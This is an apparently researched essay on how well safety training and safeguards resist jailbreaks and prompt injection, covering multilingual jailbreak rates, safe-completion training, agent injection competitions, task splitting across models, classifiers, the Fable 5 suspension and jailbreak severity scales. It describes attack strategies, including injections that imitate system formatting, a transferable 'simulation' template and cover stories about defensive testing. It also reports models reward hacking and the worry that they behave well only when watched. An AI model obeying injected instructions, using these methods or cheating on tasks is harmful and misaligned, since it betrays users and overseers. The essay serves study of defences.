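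The institute gives two likely reasons. Some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, may cover only a specific category of request. Categories with few legitimate uses are also easier to defend, because a developer can block more requests without annoying honest users. Much of the most dangerous material in biology is specialised enough for a classifier to recognise, whereas a fraudulent email may contain the same sentences as an ordinary reminder to pay an invoice.

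Safeguards against cyber misuse may be catching up with those against biological misuse. In 2026 the institute needed six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's chatbot, about as long as it took to get around the biological safeguards on the best-defended models of 2025. This is weak evidence of a trend, because it comes from one attack on one product and the institute's earlier figure for non-biological requests does not separate cyber from other harms.

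There is much less evidence on persuasion, fraud and self-harm. The institute publishes no separate jailbreak times for them. FORTRESS includes 67 prompts about fraud and 30 about privacy and scams, but Knight and colleagues left out offensive cyber operations and risks that mainly concern a person's own well-being. They say these are hard to score automatically or define clearly. Franco's tests give the best reason not to assume that protection extends to persuasion. Fable 5.1 withstood tree search on nearly all cybersecurity requests, but almost half of the attacks seeking psychological manipulation succeeded.

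Self-harm also calls for a different kind of reply than weapons do. A chatbot should refuse to help with a weapon, but it should give a user who describes suicidal thoughts a supportive answer that does not provide a method or encourage the act. The danger may also build up over a long conversation. A low success rate for weapons jailbreaks is therefore almost no evidence about how a chatbot handles such a conversation.

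### Languages, images and speech

Models that refuse plain harmful requests about equally well in different languages can still be much easier to jailbreak in some of them. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested harmful requests in ten languages. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's replies that were unsafe in six of them. GPT-4o was one of the two most resistant models in the study.

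| Language | Plain request | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4.0% | 61.0% | 15.0% |
| Spanish | 4.0% | 44.0% | 7.5% |
| German | 3.0% | 58.0% | 30.5% |
| Turkish | 6.0% | 54.0% | 5.0% |
| Bengali | 8.0% | 63.0% | 82.0% |
| Telugu | 4.0% | 54.5% | 38.5% |

Jailbreak A worked on roughly half or more of the requests in nearly every language. Jailbreak B had no visible effect in Turkish but got unsafe replies to most requests in Bengali. A developer who tested Jailbreak B only in English would have greatly underestimated the risk in Bengali, and one who tested only requests without a jailbreak would have noticed almost no problem.

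*IndicJR* (2026) tested attacks developed in English in South Asian languages and found more even results. Success rates averaged across all the models tested ranged from about 59% for Nepali and Odia to about 70% for Urdu and Hindi. The attacks succeeded almost every time on open-weight models and less often on models available only through an interface. The benchmark scores replies without a judge model, so its rates may be too high, as keyword-search rates were for other translation attacks.

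The classifiers that monitor a model can also work poorly in some languages. The AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands languages that a weaker monitoring model does not.

The evidence for images is mixed because pictures can help an attacker in different ways. Pixel patterns optimised on one model have not transferred to others, but harmless pictures made deceptive conversations more effective against GPT-5 in tests by Wang and colleagues. An attacker can also write a request inside an image. Because the model reads that request as words, the attack should transfer more like a text attack, and the failure of optimised pixels to transfer is little evidence that other models are safe from it.

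None of these studies tested speech. Refusals learned from text may partly carry over to a voice assistant if the model represents spoken and written requests in similar ways. But accents, background noise and tone of voice give an attacker many more ways to vary a request.

### Across training methods

Many of the findings about RLHF do not depend on people supplying the feedback. The formula for the best possible model includes a reward and a starting model, but not the source of the reward. If an AI judge supplies the reward, harmful replies still become rarer without disappearing. Early results on Claude v1.3 and Claude 2.0 are consistent with this, since Anthropic has used AI feedback to train its Claude models and simple jailbreaks worked on both. However, those results come from finished models and do not compare human and AI feedback on the same base model.

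OpenAI's deliberative alignment goes further by training a model to reason about a written policy before it replies. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how it works:

1. OpenAI adds the relevant policy to a prompt and tells a reasoning model to consult it.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and a reply, and a judge model discards examples with unsafe replies.
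3. OpenAI trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and reply from the prompt alone, without the policy text.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards replies that follow the policy.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for o1 and o3, could help with mismatched generalisation, because a model that has learned a general rule might apply it to requests unlike any in its training data. In the FORTRESS tests, o1 had a fairly low risk score and refused few requests unnecessarily. This is encouraging, but o1 differed from the other models in many other ways, so deliberative alignment may not explain the result. The AI Security Institute lists deliberative alignment among the measures that preceded the improvement in biological safeguards, but it still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

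A model that reasons about a policy can still rely on how a request sounds. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 in two ways for the same technical details about igniting a firework material. It answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. In its written reasoning, o3 treated the first as a calculation and the second as a request for help with an explosive device.

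OpenAI developed safe completions in response to this weakness and used them for GPT-5. The early stages resemble deliberative alignment, but the reward during reinforcement learning is different:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here $s$ is a safety score from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy, and $h$ is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. A reply can score as helpful by answering the question or by offering a safe alternative. A detailed but dangerous answer scores zero overall because $s$ is 0, and a bare refusal scores little because $h$ is low.

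The product can still be higher for a mild violation than for a safe answer. Suppose a safe overview has $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.6, while a more specific answer has $h = 1$ and $s = 0.7$, for a reward of 0.7. Whether this happens in practice depends on how low OpenAI's safety model scores borderline replies.

The researchers compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking and trained two otherwise similar versions of a smaller model, one with refusals and one with safe completions. The first four rows below come from human reviewers, who judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. The last row comes from an automated grader, which judged replies to a separate set of 620 prompts about biology.

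| Comparison | Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled pair | Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair | Reply judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Replies rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Reply judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Unsafe biology replies with moderate or high harm | 42.7% | 14.7% |

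The controlled pair is the better evidence for the method, because o3 and GPT-5 differ in much more than safety training. In that pair, safe completions clearly improved helpfulness but improved safety only slightly, if at all. On openly malicious prompts about illicit acts, an automated grader rated the controlled model with safe completions slightly worse, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor. In both comparisons, the remaining unsafe replies were less severe.

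The main test prompts were a sample of what people had typed into ChatGPT. They are good evidence about everyday use, including some attempted misuse, but they do not show how well the method works against someone who keeps rewriting a request. The deception experiments by Wang and colleagues are an outside test of that, and most of GPT-5's failures in them came from the alternatives it offered. The reward for offering alternatives is a plausible cause, but the experiments did not compare GPT-5 with a version trained to refuse.

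### From chatbots to agents

An AI agent acts on the user's behalf, for example by sending email, editing code or clicking through a website. To do this, it has to read material from strangers, which gives attackers far more opportunities for prompt injection than an ordinary chat does.

Refusal training helps little against indirect prompt injection, since the hidden instruction is often to do an ordinary office task. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To resist the attack, the model has to recognise who wrote the instruction, because the user might well make the same request.

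Developers therefore train models to rank their sources of instruction. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from a web page or email counts only as information. This helps against known attacks, but there is little evidence that it stops attackers who adapt. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, MetaSecAlign, a model that Meta trained to ignore injected instructions, resisted nearly all static attacks but hardly any adaptive ones. The ranking also depends on the model telling the sources apart. In a study by Dziemian and colleagues, some of the attacks that transferred best between models worked by imitating the formatting of a system or user message, so that low-ranking text appeared to rank higher.

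The study was a public competition with 464 participants and 13 models from late 2025. An attack succeeded if it made the agent perform a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, kept the agent's final reply from revealing it. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

| | Attempts that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (lowest) | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (highest) | 8.5% |
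| Agents using tools such as email | 4.8% |
| Agents operating a screen | 3.1% |
| Coding agents | 2.5% |

These rates look low partly because the study counted unsubmitted trials as failed attacks. Participants could try out an attack and see the result before submitting it for judging. About 13% of submitted attacks succeeded. The rates are higher still when counted by scenario: Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

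Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), citing the International AI Safety Report, gives a success rate of about 50% when attackers have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 7% per attempt, which is within the range that Dziemian and colleagues found. At 0.5% per attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed only about 5% of the time. A single figure for "AI agents" is therefore of little use to a buyer assessing a particular agent.

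The competition made some things easier for attackers. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas a real attacker often has to guess what the user will ask and which tools the agent has. But participants had only one turn to succeed. Most of the models ran without reasoning. Reasoning may help models resist attacks slightly, since attacks that had worked on at least one model succeeded against Kimi K2 35% of the time without it and 30% with it.

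Attacks that worked on well-defended models transferred much better than those that worked on weak ones. The researchers re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the others, while none of those from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants an injection that works on many models would therefore do best to develop it against the most resistant model available. One template, which tells the agent that the situation is a simulation with its own controls, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

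The link between capability and resistance was again weak. The correlation between science scores and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning version of Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on the former and 4.8% on the latter. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models resisted better. Gemini also improved between versions. The re-run attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Those attacks were not designed for Gemini 3 Pro, so the 16% figure probably overstates its resistance to an attacker who adapts.

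Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions, rather than rely on training alone. For example, an email assistant that has to ask before forwarding anything outside the company can limit the damage even when an injection succeeds. Their competition did not test such designs. Confirmation would also do little to prevent the missed deadline, because users would not want to approve every message the assistant marks as read.

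## Which adversaries safety training can stop

How much a bypass matters depends on who would use it and what they could do without it. Narayanan and colleagues argued in 2023 that RLHF protects people who use a chatbot in good faith and discourages casual misuse, but makes no difference to anyone with skill or even a small budget. They concluded that much of the alarm about jailbreaks was misplaced, because nobody should have expected RLHF to stop determined attackers.

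### Why jailbreaks might not matter much

Narayanan and colleagues begin with accidental harm. GPT-3 could already write homework essays, but they think the main barrier to a product like ChatGPT was the model's tendency to repeat offensive stereotypes to people who hadn't asked for them. RLHF largely removed that barrier. A user can still get a chatbot to produce an insult, but only by deliberately tricking it, and the researchers consider it silly to blame the developer for the result.

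The evidence on toxic text supports Narayanan and colleagues. It supports them less on sycophancy, false statements and harm that builds up over long conversations, since these can hurt people who aren't trying to trick the model. They acknowledge some of this, saying that RLHF is hard to get right, that some chatbots did harm despite it, and that technical measures alone probably won't prevent serious accidents with autonomous agents.

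A casual misuser might be a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. Such a user uses a finished product and has neither the time nor the expertise to install an open-weight model. The company that runs the product can withhold the sampling settings, scan its logs for known jailbreak strings and suspend accounts. Each of these measures sometimes fails, but together with trained refusals they can make misuse more trouble than it is worth.

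Narayanan and colleagues compare this to content moderation on social media, where platforms mostly remove posts after they are published and one missed post usually does little damage. A trained model does better, because it can often recognise a harmful request that its developer never thought of. They make an exception for prompt injection, which they compare to software security, because a single malicious message may be enough to steal personal data when a model can read someone's email and documents. They would not make training the main defence in this case.

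Narayanan and colleagues argue that serious attackers don't need to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. A government looking for unknown software flaws can train its own model, and a scammer or terrorist group can pay someone to remove the refusals from an open-weight one. The researchers would therefore assume that models without safeguards exist and defend attackers' likely targets, such as social media platforms and software code.

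### Can an attacker just use another model?

A refusal prevents harm only if the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. Treating ability as a single number, let $T$ be the ability that a harmful task requires, $C$ the ability of the closed model that refuses, and $A$ the ability of the best model that will help. Refusing can make a difference only when

$$A < T \le C$$

An attacker uses the other model for tasks below this range, and no model is good enough for tasks above it. Writing a fraudulent email probably falls below the range, as Narayanan and colleagues suppose. Finding flaws in well-tested software is much harder, so whether safety training can stop an attacker from doing it depends on how far $A$ lags behind $C$.

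The altered open-weight models already in circulation set a minimum for $A$. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) points out that adversaries could also get help from a closed model with weaker safeguards. Grok 4.5 was cheap to jailbreak, so strong safeguards on a rival product mainly keep adversaries from abilities that Grok lacks.

An attacker can also use a well-protected model without bypassing its safeguards, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) demonstrated in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. The attacker splits a malicious task into parts and gives the difficult but innocent-looking ones to a strong model that would refuse the whole task. A weaker model that rarely refuses does the easy but openly malicious parts. In one version of the experiment, the weak model wrote harmless questions for the strong model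 and used the answers to complete the original task. Combinations of models produced results such as hacking scripts and manipulative posts much more often than either model did alone. Better refusals would not have prevented this, because none of the requests sent to the strong model warranted refusal.

But task splitting also counts against the claim that attackers don't need the protected model. Attackers split a task because the weaker model can't do the difficult parts.

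That gap in ability is real but fairly short-lived. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Some abilities appear in closed models first. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use, as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If this developer's claim about its own product is even roughly right, refusing makes a difference for some cyberattacks. But the strongest models lose little of their ability when jailbroken, so an attacker who gets past the refusals keeps most of the advantage.

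When open models lag closed ones by only months, refusals delay misuse more than they prevent it, and the value of the delay depends on the harm. If the lag is six months, software companies could use the closed model during that time to find and fix flaws in their own products, leaving attackers fewer to exploit once open models catch up. The same delay helps less against chemical weapons, because the instructions would work just as well six months later.

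Attackers' own choices are the most direct test of whether they need closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, and had got into a few of them. The agent did most of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. Narayanan and colleagues had thought a government would have no need for a commercial chatbot. This group chose a commercial service anyway, which suggests that its alternatives were worse or less convenient.

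But safety training didn't stop the group. The attackers told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and gave it the work in small pieces that looked innocent. Anthropic says it detected the activity, investigated and banned the accounts. Outsiders have had little way to check this, but if it is accurate, monitoring did more than refusals to end the campaign.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) cites other reports of serious attackers using jailbreaks. According to one, the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks. According to another, Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Such reports can't show what share of attackers depend on commercial models, because a provider may notice a criminal on its own service, but no provider has a record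 of someone running an altered model on their own computer.

Narayanan and colleagues therefore seem to have been wrong that well-resourced attackers have no use for commercial chatbots. They were closer to right that trained refusals won't stop these attackers from using the chatbots.

### Bypasses as evidence about control

In *Perhaps It Is A Bad Thing That The World's Leading AI Companies Cannot Control Their AIs* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that OpenAI had worked hard to stop ChatGPT from giving certain replies, and that users soon got them anyway through jailbreaks. Most of the replies did no real damage, but he was worried that a leading company had tried and failed to rule out a behaviour in its own product.

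On this reading, jailbreaks matter as evidence of whether safety training removes unwanted behaviour. Developers hope that similar training will keep more capable models from deceiving them or pursuing aims that nobody gave them. They can't easily check whether it has worked, because a model might behave well only while it is being observed. With jailbreaks, developers know which behaviour they tried to remove, and when they test for it, they usually find it. Safety training makes the behaviour rare on familiar prompts, but ten fine-tuning examples can bring it back, and the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. If training doesn't remove behaviour that developers can test for, they have little reason to assume it has removed deception or unintended aims, which they can't easily test for.

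This argument holds even if the attacker could have used another model. Refusing to explain how to pick a lock prevents very few burglaries, but a bypass of that refusal is still evidence about the training. Alexander also argues that fixing failures one at a time is acceptable only while each failure does little harm, not for a system where a single failure could be disastrous. Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that developers cannot choose what their models will end up pursuing because they grow them through training instead of designing them.

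A jailbroken model usually does what its user asks. The developer has lost control to the user, which is different from a model acting against everybody's wishes. Falling for a trick shows poor judgement, but it doesn't show that the model intends harm. The attacker has also searched for a prompt that makes the model fail, often over hundreds of tries, and nobody searches like that during routine work. A defender of Alexander's view could reply that a popular model is used in so many unusual situations that some will have the same effect as a jailbreak by accident. That is plausible but hard to measure.

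Narayanan and colleagues write in a footnote that they see no reason to think a rogue AI would be more capable than people who use AI to do harm. They argue that society has to prepare for those people first, and training won't stop them, so it makes no difference whether training would stop a rogue AI. This reasoning works for an AI that attacks from outside, as a criminal would, but less well for one that a company already trusts with its code and passwords, because defences against outsiders may not stop an insider.

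Both readings could be correct, since one is about how much harm jailbreaks cause and the other about how well training works, but they lead to different expectations. If jailbreaks reflect a general lack of control, models should also misbehave when nobody is attacking them. One example is reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score without doing the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes 25 scenarios that measure it. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The high rates support Alexander, because the cheating serves neither the user nor the developer. The low rate suggests that a developer can prevent most of it, at least in situations that it can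 anticipate.

If jailbreaks and cheating share a cause, models that are easier to jailbreak should also cheat more. Gray Swan estimates that one attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards against chemical misuse in GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance in Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs. These figures point in the expected direction, but two models are far too few to establish a shared cause, and a careful developer may work harder on both problems. Training one model specifically against jailbreaks and checking whether it also cheated less would be more informative.

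Tests with the filters switched off would also help. If experts needed longer and longer to jailbreak the model alone, that would be evidence that developers are getting better at shaping the behavior of the model itself, which would count against Alexander. The rising expert times reported so far are for whole products, filters included, so they don't settle this. Records of real misuse matter more for judging the position of Narayanan and colleagues. It would be stronger if investigators mostly found criminals using altered open models, and weaker if jailbroken commercial models kept giving attackers help they couldn't have got elsewhere.

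### Classifiers, monitoring and vetted access

Narayanan and colleagues left separate filters out of their argument, so the success of a filter doesn't refute it. Developers now rely heavily on such safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards both inside and around the model, and describes the whole field as young. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks provide for extra safeguards once a model could enable serious harm without them. This makes sense only if the companies expect safeguards to hinder some serious attackers.

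Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented filters for language models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had a language model generate example prompts and replies for each. They used these examples to train two classifiers, one that screens the user's input and one that checks the reply as the model generates it and can stop it partway through. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the list and retrain the classifiers without altering the main model.

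Kumari (2026) reports in *Explained* that the classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. Sharma and colleagues report that they also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by about 24%.

Those prompts were fixed, so the human tests are better evidence about attackers who adapt. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts, 183 people failed to find a universal jailbreak for an earlier version of the system, although that version also refused many harmless requests. When Anthropic opened an improved version to the public in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak within about a week. An automated attack published in 2026 also got past deployed classifiers.

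As with trained refusals, most blocks fall on honest users even when the rate of wrongful blocks is low. If one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt, classifiers that perform as they did in the 2025 test would block about four innocent requests for every attempt. A provider that suspended accounts after a single block would mostly punish honest customers.

Newer classifiers use the model's internal activations as well as its text. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing some that can interrupt a harmful reply or block an agent from using a tool. Using activations could help against ciphers, since a model that can decode a request may represent its meaning internally even when a text filter can't decode it.

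Monitoring happens after the model has replied, so it works best against misuse that takes many requests, such as a scam or a hacking campaign, and is much less useful when an attacker needs only one answer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it requires 30-day retention of customer data for this model so that it can study and shut down jailbreaks, although the rule hurts it with customers.

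Vetted access helps when honest and malicious users type the same request. A criminal might ask for the same help as a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Fable 5's classifiers therefore aim to block such work for everyone until Anthropic has better ways of limiting it to people it has checked. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, is available only to partners Anthropic trusts. This arrangement shuts out honest but unvetted professionals, and a malicious user could still gain access to a partner's account.

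For closed models, these safeguards can make a commercial service unattractive to the skilled attackers whom Narayanan and colleagues thought training could never stop. Whether those attackers give up depends on how good their alternatives are.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of one of the most capable commercial models, Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic had released it to the public on 9 June. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent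 the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

On the day of the order, Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which mostly consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said outside organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It argued that if governments withdrew models over findings this small, developers could hardly release anything new.

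According to Anthropic's statement of 30 June, Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then found that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By this account, attackers could already have used other models for the task, so a refusal by Fable 5 would not have prevented it.

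The comparison is good evidence that the reported findings gave attackers little, but it covered only the flaws in the report, so it is weaker evidence about what the same technique could have produced on other software. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also called the bypass minor at most, though Techzine admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

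The exploit code is harder to dismiss. Anthropic calls the technique's output routine defensive work, but its own list of cyber uses puts exploit development in a high-risk category that Fable 5's classifiers should block. Code that demonstrates one simple flaw may not belong in that category, since security researchers often write such code to prove that a flaw is real. Still, Anthropic was judging a failure of its own product while it had a strong commercial interest in getting that product back.

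The government may have worried more about the safeguards than about these particular flaws. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, a complete bypass could give any customer the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted partners. A bypass three days after launch, even a narrow one, might reasonably have made officials wonder what else would get through. Export controls were an odd tool for this, however, because an order about foreign nationals would not, on its own, have stopped an American criminal from having full access.

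The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and had lifted the controls on both models by 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also more often flags harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests, so people blocked from using Fable 5 for this work may still get the answer.

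### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Part of the difficulty in June was that developers and officials had no common standard for how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Both scales cover cyberattacks and rate a jailbreak on four similar criteria.

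| | Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale | Frontier Model Forum's framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability gained | Compared with tools the attacker already has; a score of 0 ends the rating | 0 if existing models or tools do as well; 3 if close to a model with no safeguards |
| Breadth | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability | 0 for one action or target; 3 for two or more unrelated kinds of attack |
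| Ease of use | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill | 0 if an expert has to steer it; 3 if a novice can run a largely automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Highest if already public; 0 if it takes months of specialist work | 0 if it takes great expense or special access; 3 if anyone can look it up |
| Result | CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |

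Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, or if nobody could fix the jailbreak soon. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The Forum treats the ability gained as the most important criterion and uses it to set a minimum and a maximum for the rest of the rating.

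Both schemes turn the argument about using another model into a scoring rule. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model's behaviour would be identical, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

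This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it also means that ratings will fall as freely available models improve, even if developers don't strengthen their safeguards. A run of low scores would therefore be poor evidence that models had become harder to jailbreak. Anyone who shares Alexander's worry would want a separate record of how often safeguards fail, including failures that give attackers nothing new. According to the Forum, a zero means only that a developer should handle the jailbreak through its ordinary policies, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

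The rating also depends on who decides what existing tools can do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale but object that developers still grade reports about their own products, often with unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to play those reports down. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose jailbreak tests would get more attention under a stricter system, but the developers' conflict of interest is real. He and Barton-Cooper propose published criteria and an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them and tell every affected company. A coordination centre called CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws and arranged fixes across companies since 1988.

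Reporting a jailbreak can be difficult even when it is clearly serious. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that xAI's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated response. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme that lets anyone report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and later discuss them publicly. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI still require participants in their reward programmes to sign confidentiality agreements, so outsiders cannot reliably tell how many such jailbreaks people have found or how quickly the companies fixed them.
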